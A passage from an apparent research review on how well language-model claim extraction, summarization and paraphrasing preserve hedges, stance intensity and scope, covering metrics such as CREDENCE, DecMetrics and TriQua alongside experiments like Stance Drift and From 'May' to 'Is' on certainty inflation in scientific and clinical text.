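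*CREDENCE* reports a score for "modality consistency" of between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1, but this score doesn't test whether an extractor preserves hedges. Although modality in linguistics covers words like "may" and "must", the score relies on a list of 27 words, nearly all of them reporting verbs such as "announced", "claimed", "denied" and "warned". The list omits "may", "might", "could", "probably" and "likely". A few entries, such as "suggested" and "estimated", are tentative, but they describe how firmly somebody else made a claim. An extractor could turn "Charging may cut traffic" into "Charging cuts traffic" without adding or removing any word on the list.

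A second version of the score uses an entailment model instead of the word list and ranges from 0.98 to 0.99. An entailment model could in principle detect a missing "may", but *CREDENCE* describes this result as coverage of attributions and gives no formula for either version. The scores are some evidence that these extractors keep attributions such as "she said", but very little evidence about whether they keep hedges.

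The test for atomicity may also penalize claims that keep their caveats. *CREDENCE* counts a claim as insufficiently atomic if it contains an adverbial clause, a category that includes "if" clauses. "Large cities should try charging if the revenue goes to transport" would therefore be a violation. A repair step then splits such claims at the clause boundary. The paper's worked example uses "because", and it gives none with "if", so it's unclear how often the repair would separate a condition from the rest of its claim. Where it did, the source would entail neither of the resulting claims.

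### Similarity scores

The main quality score in *CREDENCE*, Semantic-F1, compares the extracted claims with a reference list. A model converts each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two claims is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and 1 means that they point the same way. The score then has three steps:

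precision = average, over the extracted claims, of each one's highest similarity to any reference claim

recall = average, over the reference claims, of each one's highest similarity to any extracted claim

Semantic-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Semantic-F1 has an advantage over counting shared words. When a Wikipedia reference begins "She has been a member of the Riksdag" and an extracted claim with the same meaning names the politician, Semantic-F1 gives the pair 0.91, while the word-overlap score is zero.

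Two claims can score as similar without meaning the same thing. *CREDENCE* gives the example of "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution", which can reach a similarity of about 0.94. Two ways of attributing the same statement, "X said Y" and "According to X, Y", score between 0.93 and 0.95. Since different facts can score as high as paraphrases, a similarity score is unlikely to reveal a single missing "may".

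Averaging across claims makes a dropped hedge even harder to detect. If an extractor gets nine claims exactly right but drops the hedge from the tenth, and this lowers that claim's similarity from 1 to 0.95, precision falls only from 1 to 0.995.

*CREDENCE* doesn't test pairs that differ only in a hedge. The closest evidence is the finding in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that similarity scores stayed high while certainty shifted. It is also unclear whether people prefer the lists that score higher on Semantic-F1. Across 82 pairs of lists, Semantic-F1 matched the preference of most annotators 45 times and the word-overlap score matched it 34 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

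### Other measures of extraction quality

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes a measure called completeness, which checks whether the extracted claims together support the original text. This comes closer to what a stance test would need because it could catch softened claims, which the usual claim-by-claim entailment check accepts.

Whether the test would catch a change in a claim's strength in practice depends on the classifier that makes the judgment. Huang trained the classifier on summaries of Wikipedia pages, deleting claims at random to create examples of incomplete lists and taking examples of incorrect claims from unrelated parts of the same material. The training therefore covered missing and irrelevant claims, but did not deliberately include claims with the wrong strength.

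The classifier was 99% accurate on Huang's own test data but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset. Three ready-made classifiers scored 92% to 94% on MultiNLI, though they had the advantage of being trained on it. Even so, the specialised classifier was worse at general entailment, which includes recognising that "may" is weaker than "will".

Huang also measures correctness, the share of claims that the source entails, and "semantic entropy", which rewards lists whose claims don't overlap. To compute the entropy, the classifier groups claims together if one supports another. With P(C) as the share of claims in group C:

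entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Huang trains an extractor on the sum of the three scores, weighted equally by default. The sentence "Charging is unpopular, but it works" scores 1 for completeness, 1 for correctness and 0 for entropy when left whole, a total of 2. If the extractor splits it into two claims and the classifier treats "but" as "and", completeness and correctness stay at 1 while entropy rises to log 2, or about 0.69, which brings the total to 2.69. In that case, training rewards the extractor for removing the "but".

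Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, stores qualifiers as labelled fields attached to a core claim. A checker marks the core claim and each qualifier separately, so one wrong date doesn't make the whole statement count as wrong. The qualifier types include time, place, cause and provenance (where the information came from), but not certainty, and the system extracts only objective facts.

The TriQua score is also the share of extracted parts that the evidence supports, so a missing qualifier isn't counted as an error. The statement about France's population has three parts: the figure, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If the extractor gets only the year wrong, the score is two out of three, but if it leaves the year out, the score is two out of two.

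Liu and colleagues also describe FactLens, a 2025 benchmark that rates claims for atomicity, sufficiency, fabrication and redundancy, and a 2025 classification of extraction errors that includes "alteration of the original meaning". A lost hedge would count as such an alteration, but so would many other mistakes. None of the tests described here reports how often extracted claims keep the source's hedges or negations. Attribution gets the most attention, through the Claimify judge's instructions and the *CREDENCE* list of verbs.

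### Why fact-checkers leave opinions out

These choices make sense for fact-checking. No search result could confirm or refute "Technological progress should be inclusive." A checker limited to "supported" and "not supported" would probably choose "not supported", so a chatbot's answer would lose marks for containing an opinion. Each additional claim also requires another search and model call.

Extracting everything can also make the verdicts worse. In an example from *Distill and Align*, the FActScore prompt broke a true sentence about Harrison Ford's birth and parents into fragments such as "July is a month", and the checker rejected the sentence. Averaged over six test settings, that prompt produced about 23 claims per text and scored 65.5 out of 100 for correct verdicts, while the trained extractor produced about 8 claims and scored 71.8. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison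 doesn't isolate the effect of removing opinions, but it does show that extracting more claims doesn't always lead to better verdicts.

*CREDENCE* found that splitting claims before checking them helped when the claims were complicated. Splitting raised verdict accuracy from 54% to 80% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but only from 89.8% to 90.0% on FEVER, whose claims are mostly simple already.

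Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that they used a single dataset, and they suggest testing other types of text, including political speeches. A test on speeches would need a different coverage measure, because the current one would lower Claimify's score for reporting what the politician wants to do.

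## Experiments on whether the author's side and intensity survive

Claim-extraction benchmarks don't measure whether extracted claims preserve the author's position, so the best evidence on side and intensity comes from related tasks. The most direct experiment is in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote an argument from a chosen stance, and a second call to the same model tried to recover the stance from the argument.

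### Writing a stance down and reading it back

Liu and colleagues took 112 propositions from a set of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". For each proposition, the model received one of five stances (agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly) and wrote a matching argument of at most 100 words without naming the stance. In a separate call, the model received only the proposition and the argument, and chose one of the same five labels. The researchers tested nine models, with 100 trials for each stance on each proposition, or 56,000 arguments per model.

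The results for a proposition fill a table of five rows and five columns, called a transition matrix. Each row is a stance that the writer received, each column is a stance that the reader chose, and each cell holds the probability of getting from one to the other. If nothing went wrong, the five cells on the diagonal would be 1 and all the others 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal cells, taken over all the propositions:

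rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) ÷ 5

A reader who guessed at random would score 0.2. For GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, the sum is:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

The average hides a large difference between strong and mild opinions. The table shows how GPT-5.4 read the arguments that took a side.

| Stance the writer received | Read as strong, same side | Read as mild, same side | Read as neutral | Read as the other side |
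|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 77.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Disagree | 86.3% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Neutral arguments came back as neutral 70.3% of the time.

GPT-5.4 seldom lost the author's side, but it usually turned a mild opinion into a strong one, so its "strongly" labels are weak evidence of how strongly the author felt. If it labels an argument "agree strongly", and the author was equally likely to have started from "agree" or "agree strongly", the chance that the author only agreed is 0.777 ÷ (0.777 + 0.996), or 44%.

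The preservation rate also depends on the mix of stances among the authors, and GPT-5.4's rate of 0.593 gives all five stances equal weight. If 80% of authors had strong opinions and 20% had mild ones, split evenly between for and against, the same results for each stance would give a rate of 0.82. If every author had a mild opinion, the rate would be 0.14. So 0.593 doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.4 would preserve the author's stance in a real collection of opinion articles.

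### How the stances changed

Liu and colleagues sort the changes into five patterns:

- **Polarization:** a mild opinion becomes a strong one on the same side.
- **Moderation:** a strong opinion becomes a mild one on the same side.
- **Moderation to neutral:** an opinion becomes neutral.
- **Flipping:** an opinion moves to the other side.
- **Deviation from neutrality:** a neutral argument acquires a side.

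Each row below adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Model | Preserved | Polarization | Moderation | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.3% | 12.2% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 32.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
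| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 24.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-A3B | 54.5% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 12.0% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 51.9% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 17.4% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.8% | 15.8% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 13.7% |

Polarization was the most common pattern for seven of the nine models, and flipping was the most common for gemma-3n-E4B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Polarization exceeded moderation for all nine. Only mild opinions can polarize, and they make up two of the five starting stances, so the polarization rate can't exceed 40%. GPT-5.4 came close, at 32.8%. Its overall rate is lower than the older GPT-4.1's mainly because it polarized more, although its overall rate reached 0.775 when the researchers told it to check its work and raised its reasoning effort.

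The models rank differently when scored only on whether they kept each opinion on its original side. GPT-4.1 did so for 99% of the opinions it received and GPT-5.4 for 98%, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 68% for gemma-3n-E4B. In this test, the more capable OpenAI models almost always got the side right but failed on intensity.

Liu and colleagues read through the arguments and noticed some apparent causes of the remaining flips. Models sometimes mishandled negation, and propositions containing words like "ban" often coincided with flips. Models also seemed to mistake cautious support for opposition when the writer acknowledged counterarguments. These are impressions, and they gave no counts, but the last problem would affect a lot of persuasive writing. The congestion-charging paragraph used earlier is an example of cautious support, since it concedes that charging may hurt the poor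 before recommending it.

Flips may be more common when a model has to work other people's opinions into a longer text. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles using a collection of opinion statements. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, although the instructions forbade distortion.

### Errors in writing and errors in reading

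A stance can get lost because the argument doesn't express it or because the reader misses it. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments without help from AI. The arguments all concerned the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 for each stance. The most common label for each argument became its reference. They counted a writing error if the reference differed from the stance GPT-5.4 was given, and a reading error if GPT-5.4's own label differed from the reference. An argument could have both errors.

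| Stance the writer received | Writing errors, out of 20 | Reading errors, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 opposed abandoning AI in all 20 texts that were meant to mildly agree with it. One begins "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully," and no reader could have recovered the intended stance from that text.

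For mild disagreement, the errors came from how GPT-5.4 read the arguments. People read all 20 as "disagree", but GPT-5.4 read them as "disagree strongly". The neutral arguments had both kinds of error. In one, the writer says that abandoning AI "may be premature" and that embracing it without safeguards "would be reckless". People called this neutral, but GPT-5.4 called it disagreement.

Individual people matched the reference label 74.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because each person's vote helped to decide the reference. With nine votes and five labels, at least two people must agree on every argument, so their average score could not fall below two ninths, or 22%, while GPT-5.4 could have scored zero. Comparing each person with the majority of the other eight would have been fairer and would probably have narrowed the gap, but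 it wouldn't explain the 20 arguments on which GPT-5.4 contradicted the people every time.

In a similar task on real speech, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) had a model label 6,232 statements from online group discussions, partly by whether the speaker supported or opposed a proposal (*Beyond Polarization*). The labels seem to have been informative, since groups whose members expressed more support tended to move further towards the proposal afterwards.

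That result doesn't conflict with *Stance Drift*, where most of GPT-5.4's reading errors were confusions between mild and strong stances. A model can be good at telling whether an author supports a proposal but poor at telling how strongly.

### Does a mild opinion look mild on the page?

The five labels may require a distinction that a short argument can't show. Someone who mildly favours a fuel tax and someone who passionately favours it could write much the same 100 words. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) had a model write prompts with political stances that varied from mild to strong. It notes in its limitations section that a stance which every annotator recovers may still be milder than one that half of them miss, because how easily a stance can be identified is different from how strong it is.

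Liu and colleagues answer that the errors go more often in one direction than the other. If the models only had trouble telling mild opinions from strong ones, they should weaken strong opinions about as often as they strengthen mild ones, but none of the nine models did.

This rules out random confusion, but there is another possible explanation. If mild and strong arguments looked identical and the reader called nearly all of them strong, polarization would be very common and moderation very rare, even though the reader had missed nothing in the text. The reader would then say "strongly" equally often for both kinds of argument. On the "agree" side, GPT-5.4 said it for 99.6% of strong arguments and 77.7% of mild ones. On the "disagree" side, the rates were 98.2% and 86.3%. So GPT-5.4 could detect some difference, but it heavily preferred "strongly".

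The human labels are better evidence. People read all 20 of the mild disagreements as mild and 19 of the 20 strong ones as strong. The texts on that proposition therefore differed in intensity, and GPT-5.4 missed the difference. It is unknown whether the same holds for the other 111 propositions.

Even there, it's debatable what "strongly" should mean. In one argument that people called mild disagreement, the author writes that giving up AI "would throw away major benefits" and calls for strict rules instead. This author has reservations about AI but seems quite firmly opposed to abandoning it. Either "disagree" or "disagree strongly" is reasonable, depending on whether the label describes the reservations or the opposition. Asking people how firmly the author rejects the proposition, separately from how much the author likes AI, might have shrunk the gap.

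Other experiments also find that models distinguish only coarsely between degrees of intensity. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model turned instructions containing ten different intensity words into numbers, and it produced only five distinct typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all came out as 0.50. The task was numerical and had no author to represent, so it is better evidence of how models interpret intensity words than of how they handle essays.

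In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three models and three people rated 100 chatbot answers on a seven-point political scale from left to right. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.626. This was a hard test, because the answers came from the part of the experiment in which the rating models agreed with each other least. A correlation of that size means the models' ratings follow the general direction of human judgment but often differ from it on individual texts.

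### From choosing a label to listing claims

*Stance Drift* tests two operations, neither of which closely resembles claim extraction. An extractor working from an essay written by a person doesn't have to invent an argument from a label, so the failure to write mild agreement has no direct counterpart in extraction. The preservation rate of 0.593 includes those writing failures, so it can't be used as an error rate for extractors.

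The reading step is closer, but it ends in a single label. An extractor doesn't have to decide between "disagree" and "disagree strongly". Given the argument about keeping AI under strict rules, it could return:

- AI should not be abandoned.
- High-stakes uses of AI require human oversight.

These claims keep the author's side and much of the reservation without rating the strength of either. The extractor could still make errors, such as dropping the claim about oversight, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

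The texts are also 100-word arguments that a model wrote to fit one stance, so they have little room for the anecdotes, quotations from opponents and changes of direction found in a real essay. Those features could make the stance harder to identify, but a long essay gives the reader more chances to notice how strongly the author feels. The experiment also supplies the proposition, while an extractor has to work out what the author is arguing about.

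The findings apply most directly to software that labels the stance of texts or extracted claims. A system that reads public comments and reports how many people "strongly oppose" a plan does the same task as the second call in *Stance Drift*. If it behaved like GPT-5.4, its totals for and against might be roughly right while its count of strong opinions was far too high.

### Early results from news summaries

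Summarizing is closer to claim extraction, since the model starts from a human text and restates part of it. In *P³SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether summaries keep the political perspective of news articles. They ran six summarization systems, including ChatGPT, on articles from two collections. A classifier labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right.

The label stayed the same for only 38% to 45% of summaries, depending on the system, and switched to the opposite side for 22% to 37%. Summaries supplied with the standard datasets, which Liu, Feng and colleagues describe as human-written or annotated, did no better. The label stayed the same for 43% of them in a collection from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and for 39% in another called XSUM.

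A good part of the change measured in the human summaries is probably classifier error. In XSUM, 43% of the summaries moved from one side to the other, and it's hard to believe that people reversed an article's politics that often. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, which gives a classifier very little to go on, and many of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles aren't about politics at all. The other possible explanation is that journalists and editors really do change the politics of most articles when they summarize them, and that models trained on their summaries learn the habit.

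The system that gives the paper its name tries to prevent the change. It begins with random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier compares the draft with the article's label, and the system adjusts the draft in the direction that makes the right label more likely:

new draft = draft + λ × (gradient of the classifier's score for the article's label)

λ sets how strongly the classifier steers the summaries. On three datasets, 54% to 55% of the steered summaries kept the article's label, compared with 49% to 54% for the best competing system on each. People who checked 150 of the steered summaries judged that 59% preserved the article's stance. This partly supports the classifier's averages, although the check covered only this system.

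A more recent study, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), has a similar measurement problem. Nine models summarized 1,000 articles, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled all the summaries. When the models were told to be faithful, the labels on their summaries matched the articles' published labels only about 38% to 44% of the time. But the best model tested matched the published labels only 48% of the time when it read the full articles, so most of the mismatch could have existed before the models summarized them.

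Kennedy and colleagues also told the models to write left-leaning or right-leaning summaries. Summaries that missed the requested side were usually centrist and rarely took the opposite side. But models don't always drift to the centre. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized balanced sets of left, centre and right articles, and only 4% to 22% of the summaries were centrist. Combining several articles forces a model to choose between conflicting accounts, which a model extracting claims from a single essay doesn't have to do.

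### Browser summaries usually soften a stance

The largest recent test avoids the problem of published labels by having the same model rate each article and its summary. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets and summarized each one with the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of all the texts on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

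On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got a neutral summary. Rating errors alone would produce some of this softening, because any rater will judge a few articles to be more slanted than they are, and the summaries of those articles would tend to get a more neutral rating. This problem affects the overall totals less.

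| Share of texts rated as | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted to any degree | 39.2% | 25.2% | 32.1% | 37.3% |
| Far left or far right | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Edge clearly softened the articles, and Chrome softened them less. Comet barely changed the overall share of slanted texts, but it also produced fewer extreme ones. The ratings matched a human annotator's on 80 of 100 sampled texts, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale.

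Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, a difference that Chrome and Comet didn't show. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. After reading 20 articles alongside their summaries, Xia and colleagues attributed this partly to how authors express themselves. Praise often came through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose, while criticism was more often part of the article's substance and so survived.

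Claim extraction would probably have the same effect. The extractor can keep a thesis that the author states outright, but it may find nothing that looks like a claim when the author persuades by choosing what to emphasize.

The browser results point in the opposite direction from *Stance Drift*, where opinions mostly grew stronger. The two are compatible because they measure different things. In the human comparison, mild disagreements grew stronger when GPT-5.4 labeled the original text. In the browser study, the tools rewrote the text and a single rater judged both versions, so a general tendency to give high ratings would affect both. A model could easily soften an opinion when restating it and exaggerate it when grading it. Since an extractor restates opinions, softening seems the more likely error in side and intensity, at least for news. Results might differ for opinion articles, which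 make up an unknown share of the sample.

Xia and colleagues also used a form of claim extraction to check the summaries for accuracy. They had GPT-5.5 turn each summary into a list of self-contained sentences, with instructions to preserve hedges and attributions. An annotator checked 206 of the sentences and accepted 204. This is a good result for a current model, but the task was an easy version of claim extraction because they told GPT-5.5 not to split or merge complete sentences, and the browsers had already removed much of the authors' slant.

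## Experiments on hedges and scope in scientific and medical text

The browser tools in the last experiment usually toned down an article's politics. Language models more often strengthen research findings when restating them, by dropping a "may" or by turning a result about some patients into a statement about patients in general. Scientific papers and medical records suit these experiments because their authors choose hedges carefully. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" may want another scan, but dropping "possible" may lead straight to treatment.

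### Measuring a change in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of hedges. They used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and chose half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simpler language. None of these tasks calls for changing how certain a claim is.

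The measure starts from the difference between the two texts:

certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which this difference isn't zero. It has an upward part (the share of rewrites that sound more certain than the source) and a downward part (the share that sound less certain). The ratio between them shows which way a model leans:

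ratio = upward part ÷ downward part

Because certainty can't be measured directly from a sentence, Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the certainty of the two texts without being told which was the original. It chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle, and judged every pair once in each order. If its two answers favored different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

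The percentages below are total certainty distortion. The ratios combine both tasks in each field.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
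| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, in both scientific and X-ray text. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama strengthened and weakened scientific claims about equally often. On X-ray text, GPT-5.4-nano strengthened claims much more often than it weakened them, while Llama weakened more than it strengthened.

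Rewriting in news style changed certainty more than paraphrasing did, especially for Claude and Gemini, which tended to open with phrases like "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find".

In one paraphrase, Gemini removed both a condition and a hedge. The original finding was that, if a birth is a positive life event, the happiness it brings "may be strongest" the first time. Gemini changed the "if" to "considering birth as a positive life event" and "may be strongest" to "is strongest". As with the congestion-charging paragraph, the source entails neither that the condition is true nor that the conclusion holds without the hedge.

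Hedged sentences have more room to become certain than to become vaguer, so paraphrases could shift toward certainty even if the model had no bias. To check this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom and top quarters. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, and the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. On X-rays, the figures were 25% to 30% for strengthening the least certain findings and under 16% for weakening the most certain. The difference in room therefore doesn't fully explain the shift toward certainty, except perhaps for Llama, which weakened confident sentences at least as often as it strengthened tentative ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the already confident scientific findings. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our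 analysis proves".

### Larger models and repeated rewriting

The five models are mostly small, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones on two of the tasks. When writing in news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5%, slightly less than the smaller Gemini model. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano.

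Unexpectedly, GPT-5.4 weakened more of the findings (31.0%) than it strengthened (15.1%). On X-ray paraphrases it did the reverse, strengthening 16.2% of the sentences and weakening 2.8%. Inflation is therefore common but not universal, and the same model can mostly strengthen claims in one kind of text and mostly weaken them in another. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines rewrites that add qualifications or claim less than the authors did.

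In another experiment, each model rewrote its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, the share that became more certain kept growing, rising from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five for Claude Haiku. The share that became less certain hardly changed. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

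X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings (4.84 against 1.54), so each round can remove more of them. This fits the results, but the two kinds of text also differ in many other ways.

The test closest to claim extraction used 500 complete abstracts from 2020, early enough that people had almost certainly written them. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized its main finding in one sentence. GPT-5.4-mini then matched the claims in the new text to those in the original and compared their certainty. Certainty had changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, depending on the model, and the models strengthened claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they weakened them. That range includes GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, which had strengthened and weakened single findings about equally often.

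These results are the most lopsided in the paper but also the least secure. Belem and colleagues checked the sentence-level judge against human judgments, but not the version that matches claims across whole abstracts. The comparison also leaves out claims the model dropped.

### How far to trust the certainty judgments

People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. In the check on the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Belem and colleagues note that earlier studies of certainty found similar disagreement. A verdict on any one rewrite therefore means little, and only averages over many can show a pattern.

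The model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, predicted how readers in general would take a sentence better than one randomly chosen reader would on average. Belem and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the mean answer of everyone else and got an average of 0.34 on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The model's correlation with the human average was 0.47. That is still moderate, and many of its individual verdicts will differ from the consensus.

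Certainty distortion also counts a slight change the same as a large one. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs where the judge found a clear difference, distortion in the news-style rewrites fell from 44%–75% to 4%–16%. Most of the changes in the original count were therefore subtle, and many readers might not notice them. Even among the clear differences, four of the five models strengthened certainty more often than they weakened it, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

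The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty where there is none. In an early trial, it correctly identified 91 of 100 deliberate increases and 99 of 100 deliberate decreases, but when it compared 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, it rated the second version more certain in 9 and less certain in 4. That rate of false positives is too low to explain the 37% to 64% distortion in the science paraphrases. It could account for much of GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5% on simplified X-ray sentences if the final judge made similar mistakes on medical text. More of the false positives in this small sample were toward greater certainty, which would slightly inflate the ratios.

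An older kind of classifier, which scores each text separately, detected distortion in only 25% to 36% of the science paraphrases, but it ranked the fields and tasks in much the same order as the model judge. Belem and colleagues had found this type of classifier poor at detecting increases in certainty, so its lower rates don't show that the model judge was wrong.

### Lost hedges in clinical notes

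A separate benchmark, using a different method, supports the upward lean. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used software to search 1,200 clinical documents and found 9,184 instances of phrases showing how certain a diagnosis was. They sorted the phrases into five levels: definite absence ("no"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may"), undetermined ("unclear"), and conditions a doctor only wanted to check for ("rule out"). Three models then either summarized each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient.

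Without special instructions, diagnoses that appeared in the new text kept their original level of certainty 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases, the model removed the hedging phrase and stated the diagnosis outright. It added hedging in 1% to 2% of cases.

These losses look far worse than those Belem and colleagues found in complete X-ray reports, where only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues averaged over every matched sentence, including plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues scored only diagnoses with a marked level of certainty, and they favoured documents with many different levels.

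The software that found the phrases was right about 82% of the time in a manual check. More than a third of the phrases were definite absences like "no pneumonia", so the results aren't only about hedges. The strong tendency towards definite statements is more believable than the exact rate.

### Why certainty rises

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked the models how far they supported each scientific finding, then compared the answers with the direction and size of the changes the models had made. The correlation was about −0.1, so there was no meaningful link. This is some evidence against the worry that models edit arguments to suit their own views. But few of the findings concerned political issues, and a model's political leanings could matter more when the text is an opinion article.

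Compression partly explains why models inflated certainty, since hedges take up words and the inflation was more common in shorter rewrites. But several models still strengthened 45% to 55% of the news-style findings when the rewrite was within one word of the original length.

Models may also have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing. Science journalists often use confident language, which would help to explain the phrase "Researchers have discovered", but not the inflation in ordinary paraphrases. Models could also have learned to sound sure in general during the later stage of training, when they learn from human ratings, if raters prefer decisive answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work that found this habit in question answering, but neither their paper nor the earlier work tested whether it causes the changes in rewriting.

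A model can evidently recognize a "may" when asked about it and still leave it out of a summary, so inability to recognize hedges doesn't seem to be the main problem. Du and colleagues gave 500 short passages to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked how certain each diagnosis was. It chose the right level 78% of the time, much more often than it had preserved the level when rewriting. It did worst on "possible", which it could easily confuse with the neighbouring levels.

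### Broader conclusions in research summaries

A summary can keep every hedge and still apply a finding to too many people. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for three ways of broadening a conclusion. Most of the summaries came from a set of 200 abstracts in leading science and medical journals, and 600 came from full medical articles.

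| Type of broadening | The source | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | Among patients having hip or knee surgery, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats. | Caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. |
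| Guide to action | The results support using the Mediterranean diet. | Doctors should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred approach. |

A generic is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or number attached. For example, "Children like sweets" could be about some, most or all children. A conclusion counted as generalized if it had any of the three features, and as restricted otherwise.

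The next table gives the results for the six newest models when given a plain request to summarize each of 100 medical abstracts. The last two columns compare each summary with its abstract.

| Text | Has a generalized conclusion | Broader than its abstract | Narrower than its abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 71% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 48% | 3% |
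| DeepSeek | 46% | 29% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | 26% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 22% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 14% | 3% |

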